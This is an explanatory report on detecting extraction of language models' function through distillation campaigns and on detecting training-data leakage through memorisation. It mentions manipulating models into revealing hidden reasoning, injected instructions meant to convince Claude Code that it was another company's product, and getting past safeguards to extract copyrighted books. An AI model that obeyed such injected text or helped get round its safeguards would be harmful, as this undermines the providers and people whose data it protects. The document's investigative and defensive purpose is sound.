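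The figures are uncertain. One person labelled the entire gold set, first without seeing the models' votes and then again with them. The first labels differed from the models' consensus in 75% of cases, and the final labels in 553 of 1,200 (46%). If both rates cover the same incidents, the reviewer switched to the models' answer in roughly 350 cases. Some of those changes were surely corrections, but a second reviewer might have labelled some incidents differently, and Lambros and Wilson name the single reviewer as the study's central limitation. The three models are also well behind the best ones of late 2026. Stronger models might do better, but they could not recover facts that the description leaves out.

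An investigator with logs has an easier task than one working only from a written report. They can search the retrieved passages for a leaked phone number, and in the bank logs of Yun and colleagues, Sonnet found the earlier location of the value in every case. The low precision therefore shows how little a written report can support. It doesn't measure the accuracy of investigators who have the logs, which is still unknown. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that nobody has yet evaluated their own workflow on a collection of real investigations.

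## How can a developer tell that a model's function is being extracted?

The retailer's screenshot shows only one reply, which is not evidence for or against copying of the model's function. To detect copying, a developer has to examine thousands of requests together and test any suspiciously similar model that appears. Most of this work falls to the provider, because only the provider receives all its customers' traffic. A company that sells access to a model it has fine-tuned has the same problem on a smaller scale.

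### How a copier turns answers into a model

In the formula from Zhao and colleagues, the copier records the target model's answers to $N$ prompts and trains a second model to make the average gap between its answers and the recorded ones as small as possible. With text, the usual method is to raise the probability that the second model, $f_\theta$, assigns to each token of the recorded answer. If $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of $M(x)$, the recorded answer to a prompt $x$, the gap for that one pair is

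$$\ell = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log f_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The gap is zero if the second model was certain to write the same answer, and it grows as that answer becomes less likely. The copier needs only the text of the prompts and answers, which every customer has.

The prompts and answers pass through the provider's servers, but whoever is copying the model trains the copy on their own machines. The provider can therefore tell from its request records that somebody collected a suitable data set, but it needs evidence from the copy to show that anybody trained on it.

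Copying can also target a model's judgement. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes accounts that had the company's model, Claude, grade answers against a marking scheme. The copier could use the grades for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. A model trained this way learns from Claude's judgement without imitating its prose, so a detector built to flag accounts that collect long, polished answers might miss requests for short grades.

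### Copying everything, one skill or part of the weights

Zhao and colleagues distinguish general extraction, in which the copier sends a broad range of prompts to reproduce the whole model, from targeted extraction of a particular skill. General extraction is probably harder to notice because its prompts cover many subjects, as the public's do. Targeted prompts are concentrated in one area, since a copier who wants a better coding model, for example, has little reason to ask about other subjects.

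*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a copy's accuracy, or matching the original's performance in some domain, from its fidelity, or giving nearly the same output as the original for every valid input. Accuracy is enough for a rival product. But an accurate copy may not share the original's mistakes or habits outside the domain it was built for, which would make it harder to recognise later.

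Carlini and colleagues' 2024 attack targeted a model's weights rather than its function, and was the first to recover precise weights from commercial language models through queries. A language model's last layer takes a list of $h$ numbers, the model's internal state, and multiplies it by a matrix $W$ to produce a score for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the internal state. In the smallest of Meta's original LLaMA models, $l$ is 32,000 and $h$ is 4,096. Whatever the prompts, the lists of scores can vary in only $h$ independent directions. Anyone with more than $h$ complete lists can count those directions to find $h$, the width of the model. A further calculation gives $W$ itself, apart from an unknown $h \times h$ transformation.

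Researchers extracted the entire last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under 20 dollars, and found that the models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that extracting its whole last layer would cost less than 2,000 dollars in queries. The attack relied on options that let customers see token probabilities or adjust token scores, so a developer could have looked for heavy use of those options in the logs. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them.

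The last layer is a small part of a model. In the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, it has about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. It can't replace the model on its own, so an incident record should list partial recovery of weights separately from function extraction.

### The campaigns that companies and agencies reported in 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 12 February, describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini. The prompts tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, which Google normally shows users only as a summary. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that somebody wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. It attributed extraction attempts in general to researchers and private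 companies around the world, without naming anyone.

On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's function through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for most of the exchanges, and Anthropic detected its campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

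In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...*. They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named, and said that the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024.

On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attack on its own models that began in the first week of July. In *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, an article for the security news site CyberScoop, Johnson (2026) reports that OpenAI counted 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it had fully disrupted the operation, the count of suspicious users was 15,000. A count can rise because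 a campaign is growing or because investigators are finding more of it.

| Published by | Company accused | Volume | Accounts | What the prompts aimed at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | None named | Over 100,000 prompts | No figure given | Full reasoning, in languages other than English |
| Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | No separate figure | Reasoning, grading, and inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
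| Anthropic | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Hundreds | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | No separate figure | Coding and tool use by AI agents |
| OpenAI | Moonshot AI, for a core cluster | 16,000 prompts in two days | 4,000 users | Hidden reasoning |

Google and OpenAI counted prompts that matched an extraction pattern, while Anthropic counted exchanges by the accounts it had linked to a campaign, so these figures measure different things. None of them measures how much the accused companies' models improved.

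### Why one prompt or one account is weak evidence

Anthropic gives an example, similar to prompts it saw in bulk, that instructs the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Thousands of honest customers might write something similar. Anthropic considered the prompt evidence of extraction only because variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

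Prompts that ask for reasoning are just as ambiguous. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body for the largest AI developers, lists common ways of extracting a model's reasoning and notes that each also has benign uses. For example, a teacher may ask for every step of a proof, and a programmer may ask why an agent deleted a file.

Training on a model's outputs can be legitimate. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, gives several examples. Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image generator into smaller models, OpenAI has sold tools that let business customers do something similar, and the Allen Institute for AI used distillation to develop its open model Olmo 3. Function extraction differs from these projects because it is done without permission, and a developer can't tell from the text of a prompt whether the sender has permission.

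A single account may contain little evidence of extraction. In Anthropic's case, 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account. In OpenAI's case, 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts over two days, an average of four each, and no sensible limit on individual accounts would stop a user who sends so few.

OpenAI's average may understate how many prompts its users sent, because it leaves out any that didn't match the pattern. Anthropic's average hides large differences between accounts. Moonshot sent 3.4 million exchanges over "hundreds" of accounts, so its accounts averaged at least 3,400 each, five times the overall figure. Anthropic also doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted, which matters because a software agent might get through 670 exchanges in a day, while a person might take a year.

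Judging accounts one at a time also produces too many false alarms. As an illustration, suppose a provider has ten million accounts, of which 4,000 belong to an extraction campaign. Its detector flags 95% of the campaign's accounts and 0.1% of the others. It will flag 3,800 of the campaign's accounts and about 10,000 others, so nearly three-quarters of the flags will be wrong. If the provider then narrows the list to accounts that share a payment card with fifty other flagged accounts, most of the false alarms should be removed.

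The useful unit to examine is therefore the campaign, a group of accounts linked by something other than their prompts. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, likewise separates the company's work on protecting individual requests from its work on investigating coordinated campaigns.

### Signs in the traffic

Google, Anthropic and the US agencies name signs that overlap only partly, and each sign has an innocent explanation that an investigator should check.

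| Sign | Named by | Innocent use that may look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Many variations of one prompt | Anthropic | A business running one template over thousands of its own records |
| Heavy use concentrated on one valuable skill | Anthropic | A software company that uses the model only for coding |
| Shared payment methods and synchronised timing | Anthropic | A university that buys accounts for a class and sets an assignment |
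| A quick move to each new model | Anthropic | Software that always selects the latest version |
| Requests for the full hidden reasoning | Google Threat Intelligence Group | A developer trying to find out why an answer was wrong |
| Usage far above what the subscription would suggest | NSA, CISA and FBI | A small firm whose staff share one login |
| Maximum usage from a new account's first day | NSA, CISA and FBI | A company moving a finished product from another provider |

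Shared payment methods combined with synchronised timing are probably the strongest sign in the table. Many unrelated customers run a template or prefer coding, but they don't normally pay with the same card. High usage alone is the weakest sign. According to the US agencies, Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. Sharing breaks the terms of use and raises usage per subscription, but a developer on a shared account may only be getting help with ordinary code. The agencies report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development as well as for distillation.

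Volume thresholds will also go out of date. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how attackers use earlier answers to choose more informative prompts, and so need fewer of them. A provider that sets its alarm at the volume of last year's campaigns will miss a campaign that uses fewer prompts.

One provider may see only a fraction of a campaign. Anthropic describes proxy services that resell access through large networks of false accounts, spread over its own interface and several cloud platforms. One network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The agencies add that some resellers automatically obscure users' identifying details, and that copiers automatically switch routes when a provider blocks one. They recommend that model providers, cloud platforms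 and resellers compare their records. A cloud platform might recognise a payment account that the model's developer never sees.

The furniture retailer's website is another such route. If somebody sends 50,000 programming questions through the shopping assistant, the retailer has the visitors' network addresses and session records, and it can see that the questions are unrelated to furniture. It could attach a pseudonymous code for each visitor to the requests, so that the provider can tell visitors apart without learning who they are.

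### Did OpenAI lose model function or hidden context?

The July campaign against OpenAI's models is harder to classify than the others. OpenAI says the operators manipulated its models into reproducing their hidden reasoning in readable form, but did not break its encryption, compromise a database or directly access stored user conversations.

That is an exposure of hidden context, whatever the operators did with the reasoning afterwards.

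It is less certain whether they also extracted the model's function. Reasoning texts are good training material, and the coordination among accounts suggests that the operators wanted to collect many of them. The 16,000 prompts are only a thousandth of the volume that Anthropic reported, but they cover just two days of a campaign that lasted about four weeks, and Zhao and colleagues find that successful replications have often needed little training data. OpenAI calls the activity "consistent with adversarial distillation", and records of requests alone cannot support a much stronger conclusion.

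OpenAI can therefore record hidden context as exposed and model function as not yet determined. OpenAI was still right to respond as though somebody was extracting the function, because waiting for a copy to appear would have given the operators time to finish.

The statement about databases and conversations also leaves open whether the operators obtained another company's system prompt or passages from its retrieval store. If they took reasoning only from their own conversations, any context in it was their own. If they also worked through another company's application, the reasoning could have included that company's material without anyone accessing a database. OpenAI could check this by reading a sample of the recovered reasoning and noting which applications it came from.

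The same possibility means that a reassurance from Google may not hold for every campaign. Google wrote in February that extraction doesn't usually put ordinary users at risk because it doesn't threaten the confidentiality of AI services. That is reasonable when a campaign collects ordinary answers to the copier's own questions, but if it collects hidden reasoning, an investigator needs to know whose context the model was reasoning about.

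### Testing the suspected copy

If a rival model appears, the provider can look for signs that it was trained on the original model's outputs. One method relies on a watermark, which the provider adds as the original model writes by slightly favouring certain tokens according to a secret rule. Readers don't notice, but anyone who knows the rule can count the favoured tokens. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reviews research in which a student, a model trained on another's outputs, picked up its teacher's watermark. The provider can then test the student's writing for the same pattern.

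Suppose, for simplicity, that the rule favours half of the vocabulary at each step. An unrelated model that writes 10,000 tokens should use about 5,000 favoured ones, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 50$. If the suspected copy uses 5,200, that is four standard deviations above the expected number, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tests. Real text repeats itself, so the tokens aren't independent and chance would produce such a count more often than that. It is safer to compare the suspect's score with the scores of models that certainly didn't train on the outputs. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* describes an auditor who can make only a limited number of queries through the suspect's public interface, but may use such reference models for comparison.

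A watermark strong enough to survive training tends to make the original model's writing worse. Xu and Robey (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, tried to reduce this loss of quality. They used a stand-in for the copier's model to work out which tokens would leave the most detectable trace after training, and made the original model favour those. In tests on mathematics, dialogue and programming, this gave stronger detection than earlier methods with little loss of quality, even when they didn't know the design of the copier's model.

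A provider has to plant a watermark or fingerprint before the copying starts, in answers that honest customers also receive. The trace may also be faint by the time anyone tests for it. The US agencies report that copiers check the quality of the answers they collect to detect countermeasures, and that several companies drew on models from more than one provider, which would dilute any single trace. A copier who collected only grades from Claude would have almost no prose that could carry a watermark.

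A positive result can mislead too. People post model outputs on the web, and a company that trains on web pages may pick up some of the pattern without opening an account. A company could also have bought a data set without knowing that somebody else had extracted it from the model, or trained on the outputs of a model that was itself a copy. The test shows at most that the outputs reached the training data, not who collected them or whether the provider had given permission.

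Testing many models makes false positives more likely. If a provider screens 200 unrelated models with a test that wrongly flags 1% of them, it should expect two false positives, and the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%. A provider has a much better case if it starts from a suspicious campaign and tests one named model than if it screens the whole market and reports the highest score.

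The evidence that attracts the most attention is probably a model that gives the wrong name when asked what it is. Zhao and colleagues report that some replicated models show identity characteristics strikingly similar to those of the originals, as one would expect if the training answers included the original's name. But a wrong name can have other causes. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), a study of models that confuse themselves with others, describes models that direct users to another company's documentation, and attributes this mainly to general training data that mention popular services. Wrong names could easily arise in the same way, since the web contains many conversations in which an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT.

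The name a model gives itself is also easy to change. According to the US agencies, MiniMax used injected instructions to try to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. A copier can delete the original model's name from the collected answers before training, so a model that names itself correctly may still be a copy. A wrong name is only a reason to run a better test.

### Who was behind the accounts?

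A provider can be sure that a campaign took place and still be wrong about who ran it. Proxy networks make identifying the operator especially difficult, because a network address that links an account to a reseller doesn't identify the reseller's customer. Some customers may be individuals who only want to use Claude in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

Anthropic published the most detailed grounds for its accusations. It claims high confidence in its attributions to all three companies, based on network addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. The timing of the MiniMax activity agreed with that company's public product plans. These are good kinds of evidence, and a link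 to individual employees is much stronger than a network address in the right city. But Anthropic described the records without publishing them, so outsiders have to trust its reading of them.

OpenAI says that individuals working on behalf of Moonshot ran a core cluster of the July activity, and that it doesn't know whether all of the activity was related. Johnson points out that OpenAI gave no technical evidence or reasoning for the attribution. The company told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information for security reasons. That may be true, since publishing the clues would help future copiers avoid leaving them, but readers can't judge the accusation without them.

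The advisory from the US agencies contains at least one error, in either its dates or its list of models. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025. The advisory also lists GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot used. OpenAI had published that model's weights, so a company could have run it on its own computers and collected the outputs without a false account, leaving OpenAI no traffic to examine. These problems don't show that the main accusation is false, but they are reasons to check individual entries before relying on them.

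The published request counts are not enough to support the agencies' claim that distillation is the critical core of these companies' AI development. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, less than 1% of the exchanges it attributed to these companies. The agencies drew on activity against several providers and may have unpublished evidence. Even so, it is impossible to tell from the number of requests how much of a model's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own work.

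Repeated accusations don't necessarily provide independent confirmation. Anthropic has shared technical indicators with other laboratories and with authorities, so the agencies may be relying partly on the same records. The accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic used its findings to argue for controls on advanced chip exports to China, and The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that OpenAI sent Congress a memo in February accusing DeepSeek of copying American models by disguised methods. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, places the September accusation against Moonshot amid growing tension between Washington and Beijing over AI. A company with a political interest may still be right about who used its servers, but its claim is much weaker evidence than the records themselves.

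On 9 September, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports the ministry's argument that the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique. The US agencies agree that distillation has legitimate uses, so the disagreement is about the false accounts and the breach of terms. The ministry spoke for the government, not for any of the six companies. CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment on OpenAI's accusation, but Johnson's article contains no reply.

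## How can a developer tell that training data has leaked?

The furniture retailer's assistant gave a stranger a phone number that also appears in two of the support chats used for fine-tuning. The assistant took the number from a delivery note, but the retailer still has to find out whether the chats have leaked too, either from storage or through the model's outputs. Both are called training-data leaks, but they need different checks. The retailer has to look in access records to see who copied a file, and in the model's outputs for evidence of memorisation.

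### When the stored files leak

In April 2026, Meta launched the Model Capability Initiative, which collected detailed data about employees' activity at work to improve the company's AI systems. TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026) reports that Meta halted the programme after the data became visible across the company. Washenko's *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (2026) reports that some of the data was sensitive.

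This incident exposed the data to insiders who should not have had access, without any model reproducing it. An investigator needs to know who had permission to open the files, when that permission changed, and who actually opened or downloaded them. Testing a model would not answer these questions. But if a developer has already trained a model on the exposed records, the model may have memorised some of them, and restricting access to the files would not undo that. The incident record therefore needs separate entries for the file exposure and the possible memorisation.

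Leaked training records sometimes turn up without any sign of how they got out. The developer can look among them for records it removed before training, such as duplicates or files that failed a quality filter. The model never saw those records, so if they are there, the leaked material came from storage.

Some training sets are public from the start. Ayrey (2026), in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, searched every public dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The scan found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 datasets. If a model prints a working password, that password may already have been in a public download, and its owner should replace it however it leaked.

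### What counts as extraction

In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) distinguishes memorisation, which is a property of a model's weights, from extraction, which is a property of its outputs, and adds that nobody can extract everything a model has memorised. Researchers define extraction in several ways, so the same model can pass a test under one definition and fail it under another.

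*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard test for verbatim extraction. A researcher takes 100 tokens of training text and gives the model the first 50. The model then generates 50 more, picking the most probable token at each step, and the text counts as extracted if these are identical to the last 50 tokens of the original.

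An exact-match test fails if a single comma differs, even when the output still discloses a patient's illness. Approximate extraction allows for such differences. The definition from Zhao and colleagues uses a similarity threshold $\tau$ but doesn't specify its value or the similarity measure, so an investigator has to choose and state both. The right choice depends on the data. For example, a medical note that is 95% correct is still a disclosure, so a looser threshold can work for notes. Phone numbers need an exact match because changing one digit gives somebody else's number.

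Allowing small differences from the training text can considerably change how much of it is found to be extractable. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that 1.42% of the Wikipedia sequences tested on OLMo 2 32B were extractable verbatim, compared with 2.57% near-verbatim. Some sequences had no measurable chance of appearing verbatim but a more than 85% chance of appearing in slightly altered form.

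Probabilistic extraction asks how often a text would appear. For a training sequence $z$ whose first $a$ tokens form the prompt, the probability that the model continues with exactly the next $j$ tokens is

$$p_z = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+j} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}).$$

This product shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. If the model gives each of 50 tokens a 90% chance, the whole passage has a chance of about 0.5%. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues count a 50-token passage as extracted if $p_z$ is at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. By the formula used for replay tests, a passage at that threshold has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 attempts with the same prompt, but a 1% chance in ten attempts. Meeting the threshold is therefore good evidence of memorisation, though an ordinary customer would be unlikely to see the passage.

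### What makes a model memorise a text

Repetition is one of the strongest causes of memorisation. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reviews research in which memorisation increased with the number of copies of a text in the training set, the capacity of the model and the amount of the original text in the prompt. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that removing duplicates can reduce extraction substantially. The retailer should look for repetition inside its files as well as for duplicate files. A customer who complained nine times may have typed his phone number in every chat, and a filter for duplicate files would not match those chats.

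Larger models memorise more on average, but not more of every text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested the novel *Sandman Slim* on Pythia 12B and on Llama 3.1 70B, which is nearly six times as large. Passages that Pythia had at least a 50% chance of reproducing made up 0.26% of the book, compared with 0.12% for Llama. Both figures are tiny, but a developer can't use model size alone to decide whether a particular document is at risk.

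Fine-tuning on private data is a particular reason to suspect a leak. *TRAP* (2026) cites earlier studies in which fine-tuned models leaked personal information at higher rates than GPT-2 or a production chat model. Private datasets are often small, and a developer may train on them several times, which has much the same effect as duplicating the data. The risk also depends on whether the developer adjusts the whole model, only its output layer, or small added components called adapters.

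Fine-tuning on a small private dataset doesn't always increase leakage. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compared models before and after fine-tuning on several datasets. On a synthetic set, fine-tuning increased the leakage of personal details. On a small set of pathology reports it reduced leakage, apparently because the original model had been generating plausible names and serial numbers, and the real ones appeared too rarely in the reports for the fine-tuned model to memorise them. On hospital discharge summaries, fine-tuning reduced the leakage of postcodes but increased that of names. A developer should therefore test the original model too, to see how many apparent leaks are chance matches.

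### How much text researchers have recovered

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted exact training examples from GPT-2. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues did the same with ChatGPT, using prompts unrelated to the output. Researchers have since recovered much longer texts, mostly books, because famous ones are easy to check against the original.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 models with public weights. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, calculated $p_z$ for the passage at each position, and measured how much of the book lay in passages above a chosen probability. On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of the sequences in Books3, a collection of pirated books that was part of its training data, but memorisation varied widely between books. The model had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. Passages with at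 least a 1% chance of appearing covered 91% of the first *Harry Potter* book, compared with 0.38% of *Sandman Slim*.

A low average reproduction rate therefore doesn't show that a particular person's text hasn't leaked. If a provider tells the retailer that its model reproduces under 1% of its training data, the retailer still knows very little about one customer's complaint.

Commercial models are harder to test because they have safeguards against reproducing books and outsiders can't see their token probabilities. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover 13 books from four such models in August and September 2025. They gave the models a short opening passage from each book, and the models generated all the text that followed.

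To compare the output with the book, the researchers found every run of matching words, joined runs separated by no more than two words, and discarded anything under 20 words. They then joined the remaining blocks across gaps of up to ten words and discarded anything under 100. The share recovered is $m/|B|$, where $m$ is the number of matching words left and $|B|$ is the length of the book. Because of the 100-word minimum, this measure will miss some genuine extraction.

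| Model | Share of the first *Harry Potter* book recovered | Did the researchers have to get past safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

These are the best single runs, with different settings for each model, so they can't be used to rank the models by risk. Most of the experiments on books in copyright recovered 10% or less. Newer models have since replaced all four, and a 2025 test can't show what a current model will reproduce. When the researchers checked again on 9 December 2025, three months after they warned the companies, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

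Famous books are close to the worst case for memorization because the web is full of copies and quotations. A model is much less likely to reproduce in full a support chat that appears once in its training set. But the book experiments show that a model can contain long training texts, so a developer shouldn't dismiss a complaint on the ground that this is impossible.

### What it takes to prove that text came from training

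To prove that a model has leaked memorised text, a developer needs a match between its output and the training set that is too long to be a coincidence. Cooper gives the accepted minimum as 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Shorter matches may be common phrases. The developer should search the version of the training set used to train the model, since somebody may have edited the files afterwards.

A phone number can never be 37 words long, so the developer needs another way to rule out chance. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, offer a rough bound. If a tester tries $|\mathcal{P}|$ prompts and $|\mathcal{U}|$ outputs would be about equally plausible, the chance of a false match with one chosen text is at most about

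$$\frac{|\mathcal{P}|}{|\mathcal{U}|}.$$

With 100 prompts and a billion possible phone numbers, the probability that the model outputs a particular customer's number by chance is at most one in ten million. This bound holds only if the developer chooses the number before the test, because a chance match with any of 50,000 customers is 50,000 times as likely. It also fails if the prompt contains most of the digits.

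The text must also be absent from the context, and searching for an exact copy isn't enough to check this, because a capable model can reassemble a sentence from its parts. If a retrieved summary mentions a customer's name, a torn cushion and a refund refused on a Tuesday, the assistant might write a sentence that happens to match the original complaint word for word, without having memorised any of it. An investigator should search the context for the distinctive names, numbers and events as well as the sentence itself.

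Finally, the text must be hard to guess and must not have a public copy. For example, Microsoft didn't train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, but Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found that it could reproduce four short passages from *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates. These were famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama, and Phi 4 had very probably memorised them from other sources.

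The same thing could easily happen to the retailer. If the model recites 60 words of the returns policy, it may well have memorised them, but the provider may have collected the policy from the retailer's website, so the recitation is not evidence that the private fine-tuning files leaked. Reciting 60 words of a private complaint would be evidence of a leak, unless the customer had also posted the complaint as a review.

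### The dispute over fine-tuned models

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on these conditions. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data, and collected 100 answers for each passage. They counted any run of at least five words that matched the book as recovered, unless the same words were in the prompt.

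After fine-tuning, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book by this measure, and the longest matching runs exceeded 460 words. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had averaged about 7%, with no matching run longer than 26 words. Fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels also led the models to reproduce text by more than 30 unrelated authors, which they must have learned earlier.

Cooper, who worked on both of the book studies described above, rejects the headline percentages because five-word matches are far too short to rule out coincidence and the summaries supplied the names, events and order of each passage. He also notes that 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model scored between 20% and 51% although no answer matched its own passage for more than 20 words. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on synthetic stories as a comparison, it still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*.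 They describe this as little extraction, but the same score in the main experiment would have counted as extracting about a fifth of the book.

Liu and colleagues' breakdown by match length largely supports the objection. In the tests across different authors, average coverage was 48.5%, but 77% of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in matches of 50 words or more. Multiplying the averages of 48.5% and 5.6% gives roughly 3% of the text, which is a better estimate of proven extraction than 48.5%.

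Some books are clear exceptions. GPT-4o's long matches covered 69% of the text of *Coraline*, which guesswork from a summary can't plausibly explain. Cooper accepts that the long matches are genuine extraction and thinks fine-tuning could very plausibly reveal much more.

Liu and colleagues estimated chance matches by running comparisons with unrelated books and the answers generated for them. Those answers came from summaries of other books, so they can't measure how much a summary reveals about its own book. Cooper's proposed control would measure this by running the whole procedure on books published after the model's training. Until someone runs that control, the short matches prove very little.

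Fine-tuning can also bring out text from the provider's original training, which is more worrying for a deployer. Liu and colleagues measured this with Llama 3.1 405B because Meta published it both before and after the training that turns a model into an assistant. The original version scored as high as 92% and produced a run of 2,680 words. The assistant version scored between 10% and 25%, and fine-tuning raised that to between 50% and 80%. The percentages have the weakness that Cooper describes, but the assistant training had evidently hidden much of the memorised text without removing it. If the retailer's model outputs a private document that the retailer has never seen, the retailer's fine-tuning may have uncovered it, and the provider needs to know.

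### What a deployer can test without the training set

A deployer that can't search the provider's training set can still learn a lot by comparing how its fine-tuned model and the original model respond to the same prompts, with retrieval off for both. Cooper calls this kind of comparison weaker than testing new text on the same model, but it is much easier for a deployer than for an outsider because the provider may still sell the original model.

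Suppose the retailer gives both models the opening of the support chat, stopping just before the customer typed his number, and the fine-tuned model completes the number correctly in 6 of 200 runs while the original model never does. The number is in the retailer's files, isn't public and isn't in the prompt, so the fine-tuned model has almost certainly memorised it from those files.

That result proves only that a visitor could get the number from the weights, not that any visitor has. The retailer has to search its log of completions for the number and for details from other chats to find out whether the model has disclosed them. The incident record should distinguish text that the model can reproduce from text that it has reproduced for somebody who shouldn't have it.

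If the leaked text isn't in the deployer's files, a developer without access to the training set can use a long match with existing text as evidence that it came from training data. Nasr and colleagues compared ChatGPT's output with a large collection of web text that resembled its likely training data, and counted exact matches of at least 50 tokens. Ahmed and colleagues use the same reasoning with a minimum of 100 words. If a model reproduces a long and distinctive document that wasn't in its context, the document was almost certainly in its training data, even if the provider doesn't confirm it.

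This reasoning establishes that the model was trained on the text, but not which copy was used. To look for public copies, Liu and colleagues searched two collections of web text, totaling over eight trillion tokens, for the longest matches from each book. About 90% of the matches longer than 150 words were missing from both collections when they searched for identical strings, but only about 13% were missing when they ignored capitals and punctuation. A deployer who searches the web for an exact sentence and finds nothing may therefore have missed a public copy with different quotation marks.

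The deployer can also send the exact text to the provider and ask how many times it appears in the training set, and in which sources. The answer would be more conclusive than any outside test, but the provider may refuse or may no longer have a searchable copy of the set.

### Why membership inference is weak proof

Membership inference tests whether a text was in the training set without requiring the model to reproduce it. Most versions rely on loss, a measure of how low a probability the model assigns to each successive token. Models tend to have lower loss on text they have trained on, but they also have low loss on clichés, so the tester needs to know what loss to expect if the model had not trained on the text.

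Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) developed one of the strongest methods, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. The tester trains many reference models, some with the text and some without it, then checks whether the suspect model's loss on the text looks more like the losses of the models trained with it or those trained without it.

The same researchers argued that these tests should be judged by how many training-set members they find at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or below, rather than by average accuracy. Most earlier methods did poorly by that standard. Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, had already pointed out that false positives matter especially because most candidate texts were never in the training set.

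Suppose an investigator has 10,000 texts, 100 of which were in the training set, and applies a test that catches 5% of training texts and wrongly flags 1% of other texts.

| | In the training set | Not in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Test is positive | 5 | 99 |
| Test is negative | 95 | 9,801 |

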